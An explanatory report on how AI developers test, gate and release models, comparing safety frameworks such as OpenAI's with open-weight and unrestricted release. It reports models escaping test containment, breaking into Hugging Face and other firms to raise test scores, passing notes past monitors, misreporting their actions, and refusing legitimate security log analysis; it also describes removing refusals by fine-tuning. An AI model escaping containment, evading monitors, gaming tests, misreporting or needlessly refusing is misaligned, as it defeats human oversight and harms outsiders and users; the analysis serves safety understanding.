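# AI developers that give safety testing low priority: how they are funded and how they release models

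## What safety testing, open release and low priority for safety mean

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted until the model produces useful text, code or images. Before releasing a model, its developer must decide how thoroughly to test it for dangers and how much access to give outsiders. Some developers test at length and let customers use the model only through the company's own servers. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and some advertise a lack of restrictions.

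Safety testing means the checks a developer makes before release for dangerous abilities (such as helping with a chemical weapon or a computer intrusion), harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use, such as refusals trained into the model, filters on requests and answers, account checks and monitoring.

### From training to release

The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 is a convenient example because its makers, led by ETH Zürich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS, published nearly every step of its development. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both began with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments. Developers can add a first safeguard at this stage, because a model is less likely to learn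 what they leave out of the data. The Apertus team filtered out toxic text and personal details.

A pretrained model does not consistently refuse any kind of request, so the developer has to train it to do so. The Apertus team first fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a smaller set of worked examples. About 16,000 of the 3.7 million examples were safety samples in the style of refusals. Most of the safety behaviour came from the next stage, alignment, which trains a model to favour some answers over others. In the standard procedure, described in *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025), people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developer adjusts the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The Apertus team used a shorter method that trains the model directly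 on pairs of better and worse answers.

Developers test a model both during this work and after it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, distinguishes three kinds of test: automated question sets; red-teaming, in which experts act as attackers and try to get harmful answers; and uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools. Developers use what the red-teamers find in another round of alignment, and can repeat the cycle several times. Testing cannot prove that a model is safe, for a reason Spelda and Stritecky borrow from software engineering: even a simple program has more possible paths than anyone can run, so a good test record is only a prediction about the untested ones. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026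 that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

Xu and colleagues put each candidate version of Apertus through standard benchmarks and then a manual evaluation in five languages, which covered weapons, hacking, child sexual abuse, disinformation and bad health advice, among other things. The project's safety and security lead made a recommendation based on the results, and a single risk that was both likely and severe could block publication. A rule of this kind is called a release gate, because the model may not be released until it has passed stated tests or has stated safeguards in place. Zhang counted twelve developers that had published a safety framework by April 2026. A safety framework is a written policy on which test results require which safeguards or a halt. It may include a pause pledge, which is a promise to stop training or release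 if risk passes a stated point.

Developers publish the findings in a system card, also called a model card, which is a report released with a model that describes its abilities, risks and tests. For Apertus, most of this information is in the technical report.

### The range of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of model release, from fully closed to fully open. The table below condenses these to five and shows what control the developer keeps at each.

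| Form of release | Who gets what | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff only | Watch all use, change the model, shut it down | Models still in testing |
| Limited access | Selected or registered organisations use the model | Screen users, monitor, patch, revoke access | Anthropic's Mythos |
| Hosted service | Customers use the model through an app or a programming interface | Monitor, patch for everyone at once, close accounts, withdraw the model | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
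| Downloadable weights | Anyone can copy, run and modify the model | Offer a newer version, ask websites to take copies down | DeepSeek R1 |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | The same as with downloadable weights | Apertus 1.5 |

A model can pose risks before anyone outside the company has access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access. The company later held up part of its training for two weeks while it tightened security and monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it explained that developing and testing such models was itself becoming more dangerous.

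Limited access suits models with one especially dangerous skill. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public because of its hacking ability, and both Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes.

A hosted service reaches far more people, but every request still passes through the developer's machines. A developer that monitors those requests can see an attack, close the account and change the filter. Even so, skilled attackers given ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time, according to an update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts.

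A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how people run it. Downloadable models are called open-weight models, whether or not their data and code are public. The term "open source" is usually wrong for them because most developers keep the data and training code private. Weights are a file, and a copy works as well as the original on a machine the developer knows nothing about. A filter that runs beside the model is a separate program, so the new owner can leave it out. Refusals are stored in the weights, but further training overwrites them; in one experiment that Spelda and Stritecky cite, fewer than 100 examples were enough. Researchers are trying to build refusals that resist such tampering. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the best methods so far withstand several hundred steps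 of hostile training when people other than their inventors attack them, which is a small obstacle to anyone who knows how to train a model.

Two OpenAI releases show the difference between hosted models and models with published weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version and hoped that users would switch. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can still run it or post it again, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*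 explains.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A developer that starts with a hosted or limited release therefore keeps the option of publishing the weights, and learns from users in the meantime. Safeguards for an open-weight model also have to be built into the weights before release. Omitting information from the training data is the most durable safeguard, because nobody can recover knowledge that the model never had, although a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

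None of this shows whether a given release does harm. A developer can't recall a model after open release, but that matters little if the model is weak.

### Five practices behind one complaint

People who say that a developer gives safety low priority may mean any of five practices, and a developer can engage in one without the others.

A developer that gives safety testing low priority may release a model without testing its safety at all. For example, a start-up might finish training a model on a Friday, see that it writes good code, and release it to customers on Monday. Without safety tests, nobody in the company would know what the model will do for a user with bad intentions.

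A developer may also test its model without reporting the tests. For example, a company might pay biologists to question its model for six weeks, fix the problems they find, and publish only a page of coding scores. Its users may be well protected, but outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that did no safety testing. Casper and colleagues, who read the technical reports of widely used open models, warn that a developer may have used a safeguard that its report doesn't mention. Developers also sometimes have good reason to withhold details. The Apertus team withheld the detailed criteria of its manual evaluation because they could help someone with malicious aims, but it offers the review on request.

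Safety testing can make a company look careful even when the results can't stop a release. Suppose a safety team discovers, two days before launch, that a model gives working advice on breaking into hospital networks. Management has already announced the date, so the company reports the finding in the system card and releases the model anyway. The public can read about the tests, but the company has no release gate that would let the results stop the launch.

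Another fault, specific to weight releases, is that the developer tests only the model it posts and not the versions others will make from it. For example, a laboratory may report that its model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests and upload the weights, and within a week a stranger may upload a copy with the refusals trained out. The 99 per cent figure was accurate, but it did not measure what the weights could do. In a proper test, the developer attacks its own model before release, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats an analysis of harm under malicious fine-tuning as a requirement of any worst-case assessment. Casper and colleagues looked for such tests in the reports on the ten most-downloaded open language models of 2025 and on several image and video models, and found them only in the gpt-oss reports.

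Finally, a company may remove safeguards on purpose. It takes someone else's open-weight model, trains away the refusals and sells subscriptions to a chatbot that "never says no". An unrestricted model or service is one designed to have few or no refusals or filters. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Removing safeguards is a decision about what to sell, and the seller may have reasons for it and may have tested the product carefully.

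These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A duty to publish test results would expose the start-up but do little about the company that publishes an alarming finding and releases its model anyway. A release gate would stop that company, but it would catch the laboratory only if the gate's tests included modified versions of the model. A safety-first developer, at the other end of the range, accepts a release gate and publishes evidence of applying it. Most real developers fall somewhere in between, so "low priority for safety" is a matter of degree.

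### Open developers that test, closed developers that may not

Open release concerns who may copy a model's weights, and a developer can still test the model for safety first. Apertus 1.5 is the clearest example. Its makers released the weights, the data sources, the training code and the charter of values used for alignment, and they also tested what others could do with this material. For each candidate model, they made "abliterated" versions, copies with the refusal behaviour removed, and gave outside evaluators access to them. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss federal institute, assessed whether the models could help with weapons. The firm Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland assessed hacking, and the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed overall risk.

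The stripped copies produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but Xu and colleagues found none that was enough to build a weapon at home or that added to what is already on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found that the models were of limited use to attackers, and much less useful than other common open-weight models. The refusals were not strong, since jailbreaks, prompts written to get around them, succeeded against the smaller model 31.5 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main defence against misuse is the models' limited ability. The clearance therefore applies to these two models, and the same procedure might well lead to a decision not to publish a much more capable one.

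The testing also had gaps. The weapons scenario excluded making biological and nuclear weapons because the team considered this beyond a home attacker's means. In Serbian, the least-resourced of the five test languages, the models did not reliably warn against harmful health advice, but the team released them anyway because they did better than other open models. Because the models were released, outsiders have only the team's word that the tests could have blocked the release.

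In August 2026 Z.ai, a Chinese company that develops open-weight models, announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of further testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and then released the weights. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the safety organisation Concordia AI, said in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia AI wrote the framework of Tse and colleagues together with Z.ai, so Wagner has a connection to the company. Still, Z.ai did change its approach, since Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release or of tests on modified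 versions in its report on GLM-4.5, published a year earlier.

A developer can keep its model's weights secret and still do no safety testing. It can monitor, patch or withdraw the model after release, but these measures protect people only if the company uses them.

### Three positions and what divides them

Some people think AI developers should test models first and withhold those that fail. Others think developers should release models openly and without restrictions. A third group thinks developers should release models as fast as the market demands and correct faults as they appear. These groups disagree about how much developers' practices actually differ, and about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information allow. They also disagree about why investors back developers with weak safety records, whether competition leads firms to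 spend too little on safety, and whether developers pay for the harm their models do or leave it as an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. Finally, they disagree about whether laws or investors could make testing a condition of release.

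## The case for testing first and withholding models that fail

Some academics and heads of AI companies support the rule that developers should test models before releasing them and withhold those that fail. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, are prominent advocates of caution. Anthropic and OpenAI have written versions of the rule into their policies.

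The case for testing first is strongest for a few dangers that would cause very large, irreversible harm. When a chatbot gives bad travel advice, the customer loses little and the developer can correct the model. A developer can also patch a model that has helped someone release a pathogen or shut down a power grid, but that doesn't help the people already hurt.

Most victims of such harm would be outsiders, such as a hospital that loses its network to an attacker. Customers can weigh a model's benefits against its risks, but the hospital never agreed to take those risks. If the developer doesn't pay for the damage either, neither the developer nor the customer has much reason to prevent it.

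Before release, only developers have their models, so outside evaluators can test them only when developers allow it. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". After release, anyone can test a model, but by then people can already misuse it.

Russell argues that the tests have already given enough warning. At a UN conference in Geneva, he listed blackmail, deception and the launch of nuclear weapons among the things models had done in tests, and called these results "big, flashing red warning lights and fire alarms" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). A September 2026 paper co-written by Bengio warns that AI could soon speed up its own development (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). If that happens,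 a developer that plans to correct its mistakes later will have less time to do so.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework turns this argument into a procedure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because the company publicly applied it to a model called Astra in 2026.

OpenAI tracks a threat only if there is a plausible route from the model to severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company must also be able to measure the ability involved, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy and something people can't already cause with older tools. Three dangers meet these criteria, and OpenAI sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and the Critical threshold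 if it opens a new one.

| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives someone with basic technical training real help in making a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological one without human help |
| Cyberattack | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
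| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI then tests the model with automated question sets, after deciding in advance which score suggests that a model may have crossed a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can commission slower work, such as red-teaming by experts or laboratory studies. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to get the same. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a way to make it do more.

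The threshold determines which safeguards the model needs. A High model needs protection against theft while OpenAI develops it. If it is rated High for weapons or hacking, it also needs strong safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, its policy is to "halt further development".

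OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reads one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. The company's leadership may accept or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the decision, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

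### Astra at the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent (a system that takes actions by itself).

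OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes the evidence that led the company to conclude that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can partly reflect answers a model saw in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. It devised one attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the system.

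The safeguards had to guard against both malicious users and a model that takes harmful actions nobody requested. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on filters and account monitoring to catch requests the model failed to refuse, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking functions. It also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its actions. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

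The framework led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and restrict its use. But OpenAI had written the threshold, chosen the safeguards and judged them sufficient, and it released the model two days after announcing that it was Critical. In 2025, the company had expected to update its framework before any of its models reached that level. It was still planning the update in August 2026, when Astra may already have reached the level and the company was preparing to release it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the existing rules as outdated by OpenAI's own admission.

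### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's two pauses

A security incident in July 2026 gave OpenAI a second reason for caution. The company was testing its models' hacking ability, with safeguards reduced so that the test would show everything they could do. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got past the controls, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into the systems of the model-hosting site Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they were trying to get a higher score on the test and that they broke into a second company, Modal Labs. Gioino adds that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months and that OpenAI's monitoring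 failed to flag what they were doing.

OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI announced this pause on 18 August, citing both the breach and the early results on Astra. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

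The company used the time to isolate its research systems more strictly and extend its monitoring. It had previously concentrated on the runs it thought most dangerous, but now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. One weakness, which Fortune (2026) pointed out, is that the monitors read a model's written reasoning, which research has shown is not always a true account of its aims.

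On 20 September, soon after the new arrangements began, a research model that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

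OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes a report in which OpenAI explained that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. OpenAI promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had itself attacked the repaired system. It also abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned a new one. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work restarted on 1 October, after 11 days.

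By November the company had changed its procedures again. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually look for ways out of their containment, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

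Both pauses followed an escape, although the results on Astra contributed to the first. In late September, OpenAI also stopped the release of a new model because of test results alone, which raised doubts about whether the model stayed within what users had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford also welcomed it in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but wanted independent oversight so that such decisions would not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

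### Weaker promises to pause

While OpenAI was showing that a leading developer could stop for a few days or weeks, the industry was weakening its written promises to stop. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger levels, Axios reported. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and Russell was on the panel, so these are critics' judgements, but the companies' own documents support much of the criticism.

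Anthropic made the best-known change. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures were inadequate for its models' abilities. Version 3.0, published in early 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every leading developer should do, and it puts many of the most demanding safeguards in the second group. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose influence and the ability to study the most advanced models. Similarly, Google DeepMind's adherence to its own framework may depend on whether other developers adopt comparable rules.

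Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, the company could release a model only if its risk score was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only if the score was "high" or lower. The 2025 version replaced these fixed scores with a judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

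A reasonable argument for this clause is that if criminals can already get a dangerous ability from a competitor, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model inconvenience honest users and prevent little harm. But several companies can reason this way at once. Each would only have to stay slightly safer than the worst developer, so one reckless release could lower the standard for all of them, even though each could truthfully describe its own contribution to the harm as small. When OpenAI explained Astra's release, it argued that the safeguards were strong enough and did not rely on the clause.

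### Slowing down together

Companies that no longer promise to stop on their own have begun asking for ways to coordinate a slowdown. In June 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced development. Clark compared the industry to a car with only a gas pedal (Quartz, 2026). The next month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

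On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the employees, who had wanted the means to slow down if necessary. He wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He also called for independent auditors and international cooperation on rules (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, New York Times). One reason for the urgency was that he thought swarms of AI agents could take over the internet within six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that development should slow.

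A release gate applies to a single model, whereas pacing would limit how quickly models improve across the industry so that tests and safeguards could catch up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the technical reason for pacing in a statement quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026). He said that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

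These calls don't yet bind anyone. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) described a plan for developers to agree on thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The first threshold would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not said where it would lie or how a developer would qualify to cross it. Agreements between competitors also carry legal risk, and TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's proposal had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. Denis Newman-Griffis, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

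### Objections

Many critics of release gates doubt that the tests are good enough to base release decisions on. Axios found that some outside evaluators now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and often share a single rate-limited connection. Models score so highly on the standard hacking tests that the results no longer distinguish between them. Harder tests are expensive. One evaluation company wanted to use unpublished security flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also buy. Models are also getting better at noticing when they are being tested, so they may behave differently afterwards.

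Supporters can answer part of this by pointing out that developers choose to keep testing periods short, and that testing with the power to block a release would give evaluators the time they need. A developer can also treat doubt as a reason for caution, as OpenAI did when it tightened security because it could not rule out a Critical ability in Astra. A developer can assume the worst about what a model can do, but if it assumed the worst about how a model will behave, it would never release anything, so at some point it has to trust a good result. When OpenAI set a trap based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but Barez warns that training a model to do well on tests that have already revealed a fault may leave the cause of the fault in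 place.

A second objection is that testing can cause harm. The breach of Hugging Face happened during a safety test, and Anthropic's Claude models broke into three companies during separate tests. Outside evaluators have had similar accidents with OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the filters to make its test realistic, while the testing firm Irregular had meant to keep them offline but set up its system incorrectly. Evaluators turn off safeguards to learn what a model could do without them, so the most informative tests are also among the most dangerous.

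OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If so, the models were more dangerous in the test than they would have been in a customer's hands. That is a good reason to contain and monitor tests much more strictly, but a weak reason to skip them, because a developer that doesn't test won't know which safeguards its product needs. Containment also has limits. Lawrence Chan told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something "much smarter than you".

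Blocking a model's release also does nothing about what happens inside the company beforehand. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models in internal use often have had little safety testing and run without safeguards. According to Gioino, OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that the usual safeguards were off when their models broke into other companies. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, concludes that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training.

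Most supporters of testing accept this and want the required safety check to come earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. The company admits that it can't yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The escape eight days earlier showed why, because a single false assumption about the network had undermined the safety case. An earlier check is also harder for outsiders to verify, because they can see when a company releases a model but not when it begins to train one.

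Finally, strict rules may favour rich companies. A developer the size of OpenAI can spend an extra 20 per cent on monitoring and delay a major model for weeks, while a start-up might run out of money. The French developer Mistral, which publishes open-weight models, told Axios that it sees a risk in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Mistral had a self-interested reason to make this argument, because it had received a failing grade in the Safety Index. But Barez, who supports testing, also worries that the companies will capture regulation for their own benefit.

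A framework can limit this burden by applying only to powerful models. OpenAI's framework covers a release only if the model could plausibly reach a threshold, so a small developer whose models are far below that level would have little to do. Apertus's developers are not a rich technology company, but they managed to run a release gate with help from Swiss public institutes. The burden will grow, though, as strong models become cheaper to build. Z.ai, an open-weight developer, already has a model with advanced hacking ability, GLM-5.3. If a start-up can train a similar model for a small sum, the tests may cost more than the training. Public testing bodies could take on some of that cost, and OpenAI wants governments to strengthen the institutions that evaluate models before release. Such bodies would also give the release decision to someone who doesn't profit from the launch.

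## The case for open and unrestricted release

Other companies share Mistral's objection to a few companies deciding what is safe for everyone. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter asking the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Four days earlier, reports had said that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. More than 200 organisations have now signed the letter.

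The signatories defend publishing weights. Whether a model should refuse lawful requests from adults is a separate question, and many people who want public weights are content with refusals. Mistral publishes weights, but its *Usage Policy* forbids customers of its own products from generating content that invades other people's privacy, and the company can close an offender's account. Venice, a chatbot service that also signed the letter, wants both public weights and few refusals. A company could also keep its weights secret and sell a chatbot that never refuses.

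Anyone who publishes a model's weights makes unrestricted copies possible. Mistral can't cut off someone who runs a downloaded model at home. A licence can forbid certain uses, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. Supporters of open weights who dislike unrestricted models therefore have to argue that the benefits of publishing weights justify making such copies possible.

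### What people can do with public weights

The best-known example of open weights helping a defender comes from the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's staff had to analyze logs of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. They first gave the logs to Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The logs contained many real attack commands, and the safeguards on these hosted models blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

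Hugging Face added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A provider could approve security teams in advance and relax the filters for them, as OpenAI and Anthropic already register organisations for their best hacking models. That doesn't help a team that discovers an intrusion before it has registered, so Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines. Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, gives another reason in Ortiz (2026), *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*: a hosted model that a company uses to protect itself "might disappear one day". Attackers can download the same models, so a release that helps defenders may also carry a marginal risk.

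The incident also shows the privacy benefit, because GLM-5.2 ran locally and none of the passwords and keys mentioned in the logs left the company. *How to Think About the Privacy of Cloud-Based AI* describes this as the strongest level of privacy, since no outside company can see the prompts or answers, regardless of its policy or any court order. However, running a model locally requires suitable hardware. Mistral Large 4, announced in October 2026, has a trillion parameters, and Ortiz notes that it is too large for a laptop and perhaps impractical for some universities. A user who rents a server for it has to trust the server's owner.

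Open weights also let outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission. The signatories argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Özcan and colleagues cite tests of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model, that revealed new ways around its safeguards. Outsiders can find jailbreaks in hosted models too, but the company can change the model while they are studying it or close their accounts.

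Supporters often compare open release with open-source software, where many people read the code and fix its faults. The comparison is only partly right, because nobody can read billions of parameters the way a programmer reads code. Open weights also don't reveal the training data. A researcher who suspects that a model was trained on stolen medical records can question it for clues, but can't search the training data unless the model is fully open, like Apertus or Olmo, which the American institute Ai2 develops. Defenders can fairly reply that developers of closed models release neither the data nor the weights.

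Some safety research requires changing a model's parameters. One study that Özcan and colleagues describe found that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the damage. This matters to a hospital that adapts a model to its own records, for example. Researchers can do some of this work through the fine-tuning services that closed developers sell, but those services don't let them look inside the model to see what changed. A developer could also give chosen researchers private access to its weights, but it would again be choosing its own examiners.

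Local adaptation means changing a model to suit a particular purpose. Nous Research, which makes models that refuse few requests, has done this repeatedly with other companies' weights. The Decoder's *Nous Research's new Hermes 3 AI models promise high controllability* reports that Nous built Hermes 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1. Nous later based *Hermes 4 14B* on Alibaba's Qwen 3 and *Hermes 4.3 36B* on a ByteDance model. It could concentrate on the behaviour it wanted because others had paid for the pretraining.

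Most businesses have more ordinary aims. They may want a small, cheap model for routine work, or one that won't change after they have built their systems around it. But whoever adapts a model takes over part of the developer's safety work. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) finds that organisations are adopting open-weight models for lower costs, privacy and control, and that many are not addressing the risks.

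The last benefit is political. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. If only two or three companies control the best models, they can set the price, choose the customers and decide what the models will discuss. Mistral Large 4, which Mistral says is comparable to the best closed models, gives customers an alternative, and a business that holds the weights can keep using it even if Mistral shuts down.

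Open weights spread the use of AI more than the ability to make it. Mistral needed 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips to train Large 4, and few organisations can afford that. Everyone else depends on a small number of developers continuing to give their models away. Many of those developers are Chinese, and in the United States much of the money came from Nvidia under Jensen Huang, who has since resigned as chief executive. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, expects that funding to end. Existing models would remain available but would soon be out of date.

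### How unrestricted models and services work

Erik Voorhees, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and Jesse Proudman founded Venice in 2024. The service mostly provides access to other developers' models. Axios (2024) reported that its first version ran on a model from Nous. By July 2026, it offered more than 200 open and proprietary models and had over 3.5 million registered users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026).

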